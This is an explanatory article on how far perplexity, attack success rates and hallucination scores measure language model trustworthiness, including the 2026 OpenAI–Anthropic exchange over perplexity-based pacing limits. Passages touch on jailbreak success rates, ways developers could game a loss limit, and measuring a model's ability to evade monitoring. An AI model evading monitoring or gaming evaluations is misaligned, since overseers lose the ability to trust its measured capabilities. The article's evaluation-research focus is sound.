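# Perplexity, attack success rate and hallucination scores as measures of language model trustworthiness

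## What would make a score a valid measure of trustworthiness?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting the next token, a unit of text that may be a whole word or part of one. The model gives every possible next token a probability, picks one based on those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model on a vast body of text until it predicts well, which produces a base model. In post-training, they then shape how the model answers, how it reasons and what it refuses to do. The models behind chatbots have gone through both stages.

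Anyone who builds, buys or regulates a language model wants to know how far to trust it, and three automatic scores often serve as evidence. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text, and a lower score means better prediction. The attack success rate is the share of attack goals, such as getting a model to help with a crime, that a judge counts as achieved within a stated number of attempts. The judge may be a person, a written rule or another model. A hallucination score is any measure of how often a model's statements are false or unsupported by a given source.

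### What trustworthiness covers

The review *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) distinguishes trust in a language model, which is a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the model. People may trust a poor model or distrust a good one, so users' confidence in a model does not show whether it is trustworthy.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The system is valid and reliable, safe, able to withstand attacks and mishaps, transparent and accountable, understandable in how it works and what its output means, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias kept in check. NIST is revising the framework, but the list remains a common reference point. The chapter warns that trustworthiness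 is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", and it treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition for trustworthiness and the base for the other characteristics. Reliability here means performing as required, without failure, over a given time and under given conditions. For a language model, that means consistently giving correct answers in use.

Researchers who build trustworthiness benchmarks (sets of test tasks with a rule for scoring them) divide trustworthiness into different categories. In *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) put hallucination under truthfulness and jailbreaks, which are attacks meant to get past a model's safeguards, under safety. *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* (2024) puts hallucination under reliability. In *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) measure truthfulness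 by accuracy and safety mainly by attack success rate, and add efficiency as another category. None of these schemes has a category for perplexity. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) do mention it in *The Scales of Justitia*, a survey that calls attack success rate the most widely used safety metric. They describe a test of "reliable and safe" models that uses perplexity to grade how fluent the answers are.

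Some authors go further and combine several scores into one. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, defines trustworthiness as the unweighted average of three numbers: accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias; the score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods; and one minus the attack success rate. The paper treats loss as a separate measure of quality. Loss is the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each actual next token, and perplexity is its exponential.

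An average of this kind can hide the problem NIST warns about. Suppose one model scores 0.7 on all three parts, and another scores 0.95 on two parts and 0.2 on resisting attacks. Both average 0.7, but the second model fails to resist four attacks in five. In the end, Paramkusham ran the bias test only on a subset and reported the other two measures separately, which showed that they did not move together. One technique meant to preserve safety during further training left the attack success rate almost unchanged (up 0.013) but lowered Gemma-2 2B's TruthfulQA score by another 0.04.

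### From a concept to a number

Social scientists have faced this kind of problem for decades in trying to measure things such as democracy, ideology and media bias. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators of generative AI should borrow their methods. They adapt a four-level scheme from *Measurement Validity*, by the political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001). The levels are a broad concept, a precise definition, an instrument and the resulting number.

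For example, the broad concept of railway punctuality covers everything that passengers, staff and newspapers mean by trains running on time. A precise definition selects one meaning, such as the share of trains that reach their final station within five minutes of the scheduled time. The instrument is whatever produces data under that definition, which might include a sensor at the terminus, a clock and a rule about cancelled trains. Using the instrument for a month produces the number, perhaps 91%.

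Adcock and Collier want scholars to keep disputes about measurement separate from disputes about definition. A slow clock is a measurement problem that an engineer can fix. But a better clock won't satisfy commuters who object that they get off long before the final station, because they disagree with the definition.

Wallach and colleagues find that AI researchers tend to go straight from a broad concept to an instrument for measuring it, without first defining the concept precisely. One of their examples is the extent to which a model repeats its training data word for word. The score changes depending on whether a match must be 30 tokens long or 50, and on whether a translation counts. If nobody writes the definition down, these choices stay hidden in the scoring procedure, where few people outside the field can challenge them.

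Paramkusham's attack success rate illustrates both a problem of definition and a fault in measurement. The test put 200 harmful requests to each model directly, with no attack method, and looked for refusal phrases near the start of each answer. It therefore didn't measure how well a model resists a determined adversary, which is what a reader may take "attack success" to mean. An early version also missed refusals written with curly apostrophes, because its list of refusal phrases used straight ones, and counted those refusals as successful attacks. This inflated the rate for Llama 3.2 1B several-fold and made the model's safety appear to have collapsed. The published version corrects the error.

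### What counts as evidence of validity

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. It differs from repeatability, which is how little the score changes when the measurement is repeated. Social science textbooks, such as *Measuring the Social World*, call the consistency of a measure "reliability", which can be confused with the reliability of the model. A railway clock that is always four minutes slow gives highly repeatable but wrong times. Similarly, the rule with the apostrophe fault would have produced the same inflated rate if run again on the same answers.

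Validity requires several kinds of evidence. The most basic concerns content, or whether the tasks cover the important aspects of the concept and only those. A punctuality figure that leaves out cancelled trains fails this test, and so would a hallucination score built entirely from trivia questions if someone used it as a guide to how a model summarizes contracts.

Another kind is agreement with other measures. Passengers' own records of their arrival times should broadly match the official figure, and a measure of punctuality should not track ticket prices more closely than lateness. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this test in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight with technical problems, and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should put the models in roughly the same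 order.

Rankings agreed for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, but about as well across different capabilities as within one. They often disagreed for safety, where the correlation between two rankings was frequently close to zero or negative among benchmarks of refusal, bias and unsafe content detection. Agreement also depended on how the benchmarks produced their scores, sometimes more than on their subject. Across three formats (multiple choice, free answers matched against a key, and free answers graded by a model), a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

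BBQ, the bias test in Paramkusham's average, did badly under this scrutiny because its accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to choose who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may an unbiased model that reasons poorly.

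Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Safety may have many aspects, and two sound tests of different aspects need not agree. That is a fair defense of the individual benchmarks, but it gives little support for treating a single safety score as a measure of safety in general.

Agreement between two scores also doesn't show why they agree. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, uses a stricter definition from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, under which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the score. Anything else that changes the score threatens validity, such as test questions that leaked into the training data or a prompt format that happens to suit one model. The individual characteristics of trustworthiness are more likely to meet this condition than trustworthiness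 as a whole, since it is doubtful that all seven act as one cause. Desai and colleagues mention a respectable alternative, a composite score that doesn't assume a single cause. The Apgar score for newborn babies, for example, combines five signs that need not correlate with one another or reflect a single hidden property. Whoever builds such a composite must justify the choice of parts and their weights.

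Buyers would most like evidence that a score predicts later outcomes. A good punctuality figure should help predict how many passengers will miss their connections next month. Similarly, a good hallucination score would predict how many false statements a company's staff will receive once they start using the language model.

### Valid for which decision?

A regulator may find the 91% useful for comparing this year with last year, but the same figure may mislead a commuter who changes trains halfway along the line. The validity of a score therefore depends on its use, and Wallach and colleagues hold that people must re-examine it whenever they take an instrument into a new context. Huang and colleagues similarly warn that a high trustworthiness score in their own results does not imply that a model is reliable or trustworthy in all contexts.

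A model's score depends partly on the test's mix of questions. Suppose a model answers 95% of easy questions correctly and 60% of hard ones. It will score 88% on a test with four easy questions for every hard one, but 67% in a clinic whose staff ask four hard questions for every easy one. As long as its accuracy on each type stays the same, an analyst who knows the clinic's mix can reweight the test results to get the right figure. If developers retrain the model or change its instructions, its accuracy on each type may change, and reweighting the old results would then give the wrong figure. Paramkusham reports that the attack success rate of Gemma-2 2B rose by about ten percentage points after further training on medical questions, so a buyer relying on the original model's score would have underestimated the retrained model's rate.

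A score's validity depends as much on the claim it is used to support as on the setting. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) judge GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school arithmetic problems, to be a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics. They are more cautious about extending the same score to a claim about logical reasoning.

### What benchmark designers do about it

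That judgment comes from a systematic review of 445 benchmark articles. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening for relevance with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, left 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers then answered the same questions about each article, covering what it was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what it claimed.

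| What the benchmark articles did | Share of 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compared results with other benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% |
| Compared results with human performance | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
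| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested and noted that this was frequent among alignment benchmarks, which have targets such as "harmlessness". According to the review's codebook, the figure for realistic settings includes only 23 benchmarks that compared their results with results from more realistic use, along with 119 that reviewers marked as realistic in themselves. Direct evidence that a score carries over to practice is therefore rare.

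The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some influential ones. In most cases, a single reviewer made the initial judgments. Two people assessed 46 of the articles, and their agreement was moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The counts also cover only what the articles report, so an article that offers no evidence of validity may still contain a sound benchmark, though its readers have no way of knowing.

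The validity of perplexity, attack success rates and hallucination scores depends on whether the quantity is well defined, whether the test measures it accurately, and whether it bears on the property that people claim for the model. An attack success rate may refer to one attempt or to a hundred, and until someone fixes the estimand, the exact quantity that the score should estimate, it is unclear what would make one test better than another. Measurement can also be inaccurate, as when a curly apostrophe was enough to multiply one model's attack success rate. Perplexity has an exact formula and a computer can calculate it with hardly any error, so most of the argument about it concerns whether good prediction has much to do with trustworthiness.

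## What does perplexity measure, and does it track capability?

An evaluator computes perplexity from a text that already exists, and the model writes nothing during the test. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the procedure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Show the model the first three words and look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". Do the same for every other token, and the loss, also called log-perplexity, follows from these probabilities. For a text of T tokens, with ln for the natural logarithm:

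loss = −(1/T) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2, given token 1) + … + ln p(token T, given all earlier tokens)]

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a text opens with "The train was" and continues "late again today", and that each of the last three words is one token. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.125 and 0.25, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 2.08 and 1.39. The loss is the average of these logarithms, 1.39, and the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. A model that spread its probability evenly over four tokens at every step would get the same perplexity.

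Because the formula averages logarithms, a very low probability for a single word can raise the perplexity a lot. If the model had given "today" a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity would have been 54 instead of 4, even with the other two predictions unchanged.

A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every actual token a probability of 1. No model can do this on ordinary text, because most sentences could reasonably have continued in several ways. For example, "The train was late again" could be followed by "yesterday" or "today". Some loss is therefore unavoidable, and nobody knows exactly how much for a given text.

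### Why two perplexities may not be comparable

Perplexity is an average per token, and different families of models use different tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models each give a 200-byte text (about 200 English characters) a total log-probability of −100 nats, where a nat is the unit of natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits. They predict the text equally well. If the first model's tokenizer splits the text into 50 tokens, the loss is 2 nats per token and the perplexity is 7.4. If the second model's tokenizer splits it into 40 tokens, the loss is 2.5 and the perplexity is 12.2. The second model has a higher perplexity only because its tokenizer splits the text into fewer, longer tokens.

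Dividing by bytes instead of tokens solves this. The 100 nats equal 144 bits, which over 200 bytes is 0.72 bits per byte for both models.

Taylor and McCoy use a different correction, which keeps the perplexity scale but converts every model to the same number of tokens. If model B splits a text into n_B tokens and the reference tokenizer splits it into n_A, they raise B's perplexity to the power n_B/n_A. With the 50-token split as the reference, the second model's perplexity of 12.2 becomes 12.2^(40/50), which is 7.4.

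They applied this to base models from five families on WikiText-2, a public test set of Wikipedia articles, with the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 as the reference. (Their abstract counts 19 models, but their results list 18.) The Mixtral tokenizer produced 328,704 tokens, 13.8% more than Llama 3's 288,768, so the Mixtral models' uncorrected perplexities were too low for a fair comparison. Correction raised the perplexity of Mixtral 8x7B from 4.10 to 4.99, or 21.6%, the largest change for any model. Google's Gemma 3 27B, which had ranked below it at 4.74, then ranked slightly above it at 4.90. Every correction outside the Mixtral family was below 10%, but some still reversed the order of closely ranked models. For example, Qwen 2.5 1.5B ranked above Llama 3.2 1B before the correction and below it afterwards.

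The correction assumes that a text holds the same total information however a tokenizer splits it. Taylor and McCoy acknowledge that some ways of splitting may make prediction easier or harder. A model could also have produced the same text from other sequences of tokens, but the usual calculation counts only one. Adding up the probabilities of all possible splits would be more exact but takes far more computation.

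Perplexity depends on the text used to measure it, even with a perfect correction for tokenization. Program code is full of brackets, repeated names and fixed phrases, so many of its tokens are easy to predict. GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's own code is about 0.91, which gives a perplexity of 2.5, while Llama 3.1 70B has a perplexity of 2.8 on WikiText-2. Because the texts differ, these figures can't be used to rank the two models, and neither helps much in choosing a model for another kind of text, such as legal letters in Welsh.

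Perplexity also depends on how much preceding text the model has, because models predict worse with less of it. Evaluators often cut a long text into windows and process each one separately, so with shorter windows, more of the tokens have little text before them. Suppose a model's average loss is 4 nats per token on the first 100 tokens of each window and 2 nats per token after that. Its perplexity is 11.0 with windows of 500 tokens and 8.2 with windows of 2,000 tokens. An evaluator could present this drop as an improvement in the model, although only the window length changed.

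Leaked test text also makes a model look better than it is. If a model has a loss of 2 on text outside its training data, but 5% of the test consists of passages it memorized in training and predicts with a loss of 0.1, its perplexity drops from 7.4 to 6.7. Taylor and McCoy found that doubling the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, cut corrected perplexity by about 18.5%. At that rate, the leak in this example would make the model look more than a third larger than it is.

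Developers can guard against leaks by testing on private text, as OpenAI does with its own code. But then outsiders can't repeat the measurement or find out how closely the test resembles the training data.

### From prediction to capability

Predicting the next token can require skill. Suppose a text contains "17 × 24 =" followed by 408. A model that can't multiply has to spread its probability over many numbers, while one that can multiply puts nearly all of it on 408, so its loss on that token is close to zero. The same applies to the last step of a proof or the line of code that fixes a bug.

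But the average loss gives the 408 no more weight than a comma. If one token in a thousand requires arithmetic, and a model improves from a probability of 0.01 to 0.99 on all of those tokens, its average loss falls by less than 0.005. A large gain in one skill can therefore barely change the average, and two models with equal loss may be good at different things.

The case for loss as a general measure of capability therefore depends on evidence that skills usually improve together as loss falls. Part of that evidence is that loss falls predictably. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that it follows a smooth curve, close to a power law, as developers increase model size, training data and computing power. Developers can thus train small models and extrapolate to larger ones. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described predicting the model's final loss on the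 company's internal code from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems from somewhat larger runs.

Taylor and McCoy's results show the same regularity on a small scale. Across 13 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, a straight line relating the logarithms of size and corrected perplexity explained 94% of the variation. Llama 4 Scout, which was not in that group, was a clear exception. It uses about 17 billion parameters for each token, but its perplexity was worse than that of a Llama model with 3 billion. Taylor and McCoy take this as a sign of an inefficient design. They may be right, but they didn't test the models on any tasks, so Scout could be a weak model or could just be poor at predicting Wikipedia.

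Zhengxiao Du and colleagues tested the link between loss and task performance more directly in 2024. They trained models of different sizes on different amounts of data and found that models with the same loss did about equally well on a range of tasks. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level. Loss therefore predicted performance better than size did. However, the researchers kept the training text, tokenizer and architecture fixed, and all three differ between rival companies.

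### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist made a much broader case for perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes most modern AI techniques as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. Compression and prediction are equivalent here because a good predictor can store likely text in very few bits. The 200-byte text takes up 1,600 bits on a disk, but a model that gives it a log-probability of −100 nats could store it in about 144 bits, an eleventh of the space.

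Pachocki wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and to use it in shared safety standards. They would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not exceed them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's base models on held-out code, which the company kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since got below 0.8. A model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

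These small differences are averages per token, so they add up over a long text. Over 1,000 tokens of code, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 comes to 150 nats, which makes the probability that the better model gives the actual text about 10^65 times higher.

Loss has practical advantages over benchmarks and training compute as a measure of capability. Benchmarks become less useful as models approach full marks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, grants that loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and Raschka finds it fascinating how closely loss still follows the performance that people perceive in use. Regulators have favored training compute because it is easy to count, but it doesn't reflect better training methods, whereas loss falls when a better method gets more out of the same compute. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's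 Loss Curve*, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had estimated.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The larger GPT-4.5 is an exception. Yet few users would say that OpenAI's models didn't improve in that time. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all the progress came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

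Part of the flat stretch might also be an artifact of tokenization. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the curve corrects for that. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. A change of that size could mask real progress. Don't Worry About the Vase also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a product of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI admits having only a small amount of held-out text.

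Knowing what a given loss implies is a harder problem for anyone who wants to set limits. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear where on OpenAI's scale. The connection between 0.76 and new mathematics was observed after the fact, at a single company, so it gives no firm reason to expect a particular ability at 0.70. The models that do this work have normally been through post-training as well, so loss may explain only part of their ability.

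*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself concedes. Laboratories are hard to compare, loss is far removed from any test a developer could act on, it doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining (the stage that produces the base model), and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues think the first is easy to solve, because a reasonable third party could assemble a shared test set for all the leading companies. That party would also have to report results in bits per byte and use a fixed window length.

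### The acceleration of 2026

The loss of OpenAI's models began to drop faster after GPT-5.2. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the values for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. They fitted two straight lines to the published figures for 13 models, leaving out an unreleased one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

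The factor of seven is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR puts the acceleration between fourfold and tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend. A few models, all from one company, determine the second line.

OpenAI's history may explain much of the break. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Around March 2026, when the curve bends, it released a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of improvements together and then trained a few larger models in quick succession. The steep line would then reflect OpenAI catching up and would be weak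 evidence about the pace of the field.

Anthropic's curve gives this some support. Techkoll reports that METR finds Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was almost flat. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

If loss tracks capability, other measures of capability should show a similar break. In a research note published on December 5, 2026, METR looked for one in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number, and in an index of its own. Neither index departs from its trend when the loss does.

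Capability growth had sped up earlier, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. *have ai capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, the research group behind the first of these indices, dates an acceleration to the few months in which reasoning models arrived. At that time, developers were using more reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. They were also letting models use more computation on each answer.

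METR's note offers a possible explanation, though such notes get less review than its reports. Models may differ in how well they use many output tokens. A base model's loss measures how well it predicts a single token without working anything out first, whereas the capability indices allow a model to write at length before answering. A model that gets better at using those extra tokens can therefore improve on benchmarks with almost no change in loss. If OpenAI's models improved mainly in this way in one period and mainly at prediction in another, that would explain why loss and capability accelerated at different times.

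### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic responded to OpenAI on December 4, 2026 with its own loss curve and an argument against relying on it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, the first being that it leaves out everything reinforcement learning adds.

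As evidence, he compares OpenAI's own losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Faisal and 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the same scores for the four OpenAI models, and Lorica confirms the scores for GPT-4o and o3. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, gives each model's loss.

| Model | Loss of the base model | Capability index |
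|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 differ by at most 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in capability. GPT-4.5 has clearly the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but their capability scores are 130, 133 and 140.

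These numbers are evidence against the idea that loss ranks finished models, but they fit a narrower claim, that loss tracks what pretraining contributes and post-training adds a varying amount on top. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without a long chain of reasoning, and the one with the lower loss scored ten points higher, though a comparison of two models can't prove a rule.

Faisal quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities but no upper bound. A low loss is decent evidence that a model can do a lot, but a high loss is poor evidence that it can't. A lower bound helps researchers judge whether a training run is going well, but a safety limit needs an upper bound because it is meant to guarantee that a model is not yet too capable.

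The capability index also has weaknesses. The version Kaplan uses is internal to Anthropic, and benchmarks may favor the kinds of tasks that developers target with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions. The gains that loss does not capture may therefore be smaller on unfamiliar work than the jump from 127 to 149 implies.

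His second objection is that developers could easily game a limit on loss. A developer under such a limit would want its model to score badly. Changing how the model learns or how the test is formatted can raise the measured loss without making the model less capable. According to 凤凰网科技's report of the argument, this workaround would cost almost nothing.

Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which a company could surely build. Such a model gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so a single one in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. In a milder version, suppose that one token in a hundred contains a Z and that the model gives each of these a probability of one in a million. Each then has a loss of 13.8 nats, which raises the model's average loss from 0.76 to 0.89, close to GPT-4's.

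Anyone who looked at the individual tokens would notice this trick. Larsen and colleagues worry more about cases where it is unclear what counts as gaming. A company might switch to a training objective other than predicting the next token, adopt an odd tokenizer, or add training data that happens to worsen the loss, for reasons it could defend. They think competent auditors would have to read the training code and the data. The auditors might also train the model a little further to check for hidden ability.

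Kaplan's third objection is that under a limit, companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning. He considers this more dangerous because it carries a greater risk that a model will behave in ways people don't intend. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of its recent incidents. According to oaoage, Kaplan describes his evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, and says no solid science of alignment exists yet.

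Larsen and colleagues share much of this concern. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build still more capable systems despite the limit. They also expect companies to keep discovering better pretraining methods that they couldn't use under the limit. If the limit were lifted or a company broke it, those methods would allow a sudden jump. They still favor the limit because they think even an incomplete rule would gain time, and the companies could amend it once it was in place.

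### Common ground

The two scientists' positions are fairly close, although headlines presented their exchange as a clash. Both regard loss as a real measure of progress in pretraining, and both published figures that companies normally keep secret. Kaplan accepts the idea of common limits, and Pachocki had never proposed basing them on loss alone. Kaplan's first objection, advances outside pretraining, was already on Pachocki's list of difficulties.

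Pachocki and Kaplan differ on how much weight to give loss. Pachocki treats it as the key to understanding progress in AI, alongside other measurements. Kaplan would keep it as one measure among several and add three more: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants outside auditors inside the laboratories, who could check the numbers on models that the public can't access.

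The evidence so far favors Kaplan on finished models. For base models from one developer, tested on the same private text with the same tokenizer, lower loss is good evidence of greater general capability. After reinforcement learning, or between models from different companies, loss is too weakly related to capability to rank the models. Two of the measures Kaplan wants to add also concern how a model behaves and what people do with it, and a base model's average error on a file of code has no direct bearing on either.

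## Does low perplexity mean that a model's answers are correct and safe?

A person who asks a model a question usually sees one answer and wants it to be right. Perplexity depends on how much probability the model gave the right answer, so two models can give the same answers and still have different perplexities.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work out how accuracy and confidence combine. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, is right a share a of the time, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. The correct answer then had a probability of c whenever the model was right and 1 − c whenever it was wrong, so:

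loss = −a × ln(c) − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

Here is what the formula gives for three imaginary models.

| Accuracy | Confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1.65 |
| 85% | 99% | 2.01 |
| 90% | 60% | 1.74 |

Choosing by perplexity would select the least accurate of the three models. The 85% accurate model scores badly because it is very confident even when it is wrong. A wrong answer adds 4.6 nats to the loss at 99% confidence, compared with 1.6 nats at 80% confidence, while a right answer adds only 0.2 nats less. A model with 99% confidence would have to be right 89.3% of the time to reach a perplexity of 1.65. The 90% accurate model scores badly because it is underconfident, giving its right answers a probability of only 0.6.

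Perplexity is a reasonable score for a model's probabilities. The 80% model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. The 85% model makes fifteen mistakes in a hundred answers, but its confidence implies only one. A doctor who looks at the probabilities before ordering more tests is therefore better off with the 80% model. But most users never see the probabilities, and software that simply takes the top answer is better off with the 85% model.

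### A wrong copy with near-perfect perplexity

Real models are more confident in some answers than in others, so the formula describes them only roughly. Veličković and colleagues also prove a theorem that doesn't require uniform confidence. It concerns a task in which a model must copy a string of zeros and ones. They assume that there is some infinite string from which the model can correctly copy an opening stretch of any length, always giving the correct next bit a probability clearly above one half. The argument then has four steps.

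1. Take the first N bits of that string and flip one of them to make a second string.
2. If N is large enough, the two strings differ in only a tiny share of their positions. A continuity theorem, which Pasten and colleagues proved in 2025, guarantees that the model's probabilities will then be almost the same for both.
3. The model therefore still gives every bit of the original string a probability above one half, and it writes out the original. As a copy of the second string, this is wrong at the flipped bit.
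4. The mistake adds one large term to the loss, but the average divides that term by N. As N grows, the perplexities of the right copy and the wrong copy converge.

Suppose N is 1,000 and the model gives a probability of 0.999 to every bit it writes. The perplexity is 1.001 for the right copy and 1.008 for the wrong one. If the model copies the original string with complete certainty, the perplexity of the wrong copy gets arbitrarily close to 1. The mistake also becomes hard to correct through training, because the training signal from it shrinks along with the loss.

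Some of the assumptions are mild. The model must be a decoder-only Transformer, the design behind most chatbots, with one of the common ways of encoding word order. It must always pick the most probable bit, and the software must keep every probability above zero. If the model instead picks bits at random according to their probabilities, a weaker version of the theorem holds as long as errors remain rare over the whole string. The assumption that the model can copy perfectly at any length is far more demanding, since models can take in only so much text and have difficulty copying long strings. The theorem also doesn't establish how long the strings must be or how often a user would meet one of the bad ones.

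A perplexity near 1 is a fair measure of a chatty email copied with one wrong bit in a thousand, since the copy is 99.9% right. But in a payment instruction, one wrong digit in the account number can send the money to a stranger.

Veličković and colleagues checked the prediction on a small Transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits and on Gemma 3 4B, a small general-purpose model. They compared a string of zeros with a string that ended in a single 1. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply, while the perplexities of the two strings moved closer together. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because the model sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

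They then looked at how often perplexity misranks models in practice, using the parity task, where a model must say whether a string contains an odd number of ones. They trained a Transformer on strings of up to 16 bits for 5,000 steps, saving a copy every 100 steps, and tested all the copies. On new strings of the lengths seen in training, perplexity predicted accuracy well. The correlation between log-perplexity and accuracy was −0.94, close to the ideal of −1, at which lower perplexity always goes with higher accuracy. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, so copies with worse perplexity tended to be more accurate. The most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities and was among the most confident.

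This result comes from one small model on a task where Transformers are known to fail on longer inputs, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are. But it suggests they are more likely on unfamiliar inputs, since perplexity worked well on inputs like those in training and failed on unfamiliar ones. Those are also the inputs where a buyer without an answer key would most want a substitute for accuracy.

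### Long texts

Developers who extend how much text a model can take in have often cited low perplexity on long documents as proof of success. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) gave an early warning against this. It found that LLaMA2, which can handle only 4,096 tokens, had about the same perplexity as models built for much longer texts. LLaMA2 couldn't have used the distant parts of the documents, and evidently it hardly needed them to predict the next word.

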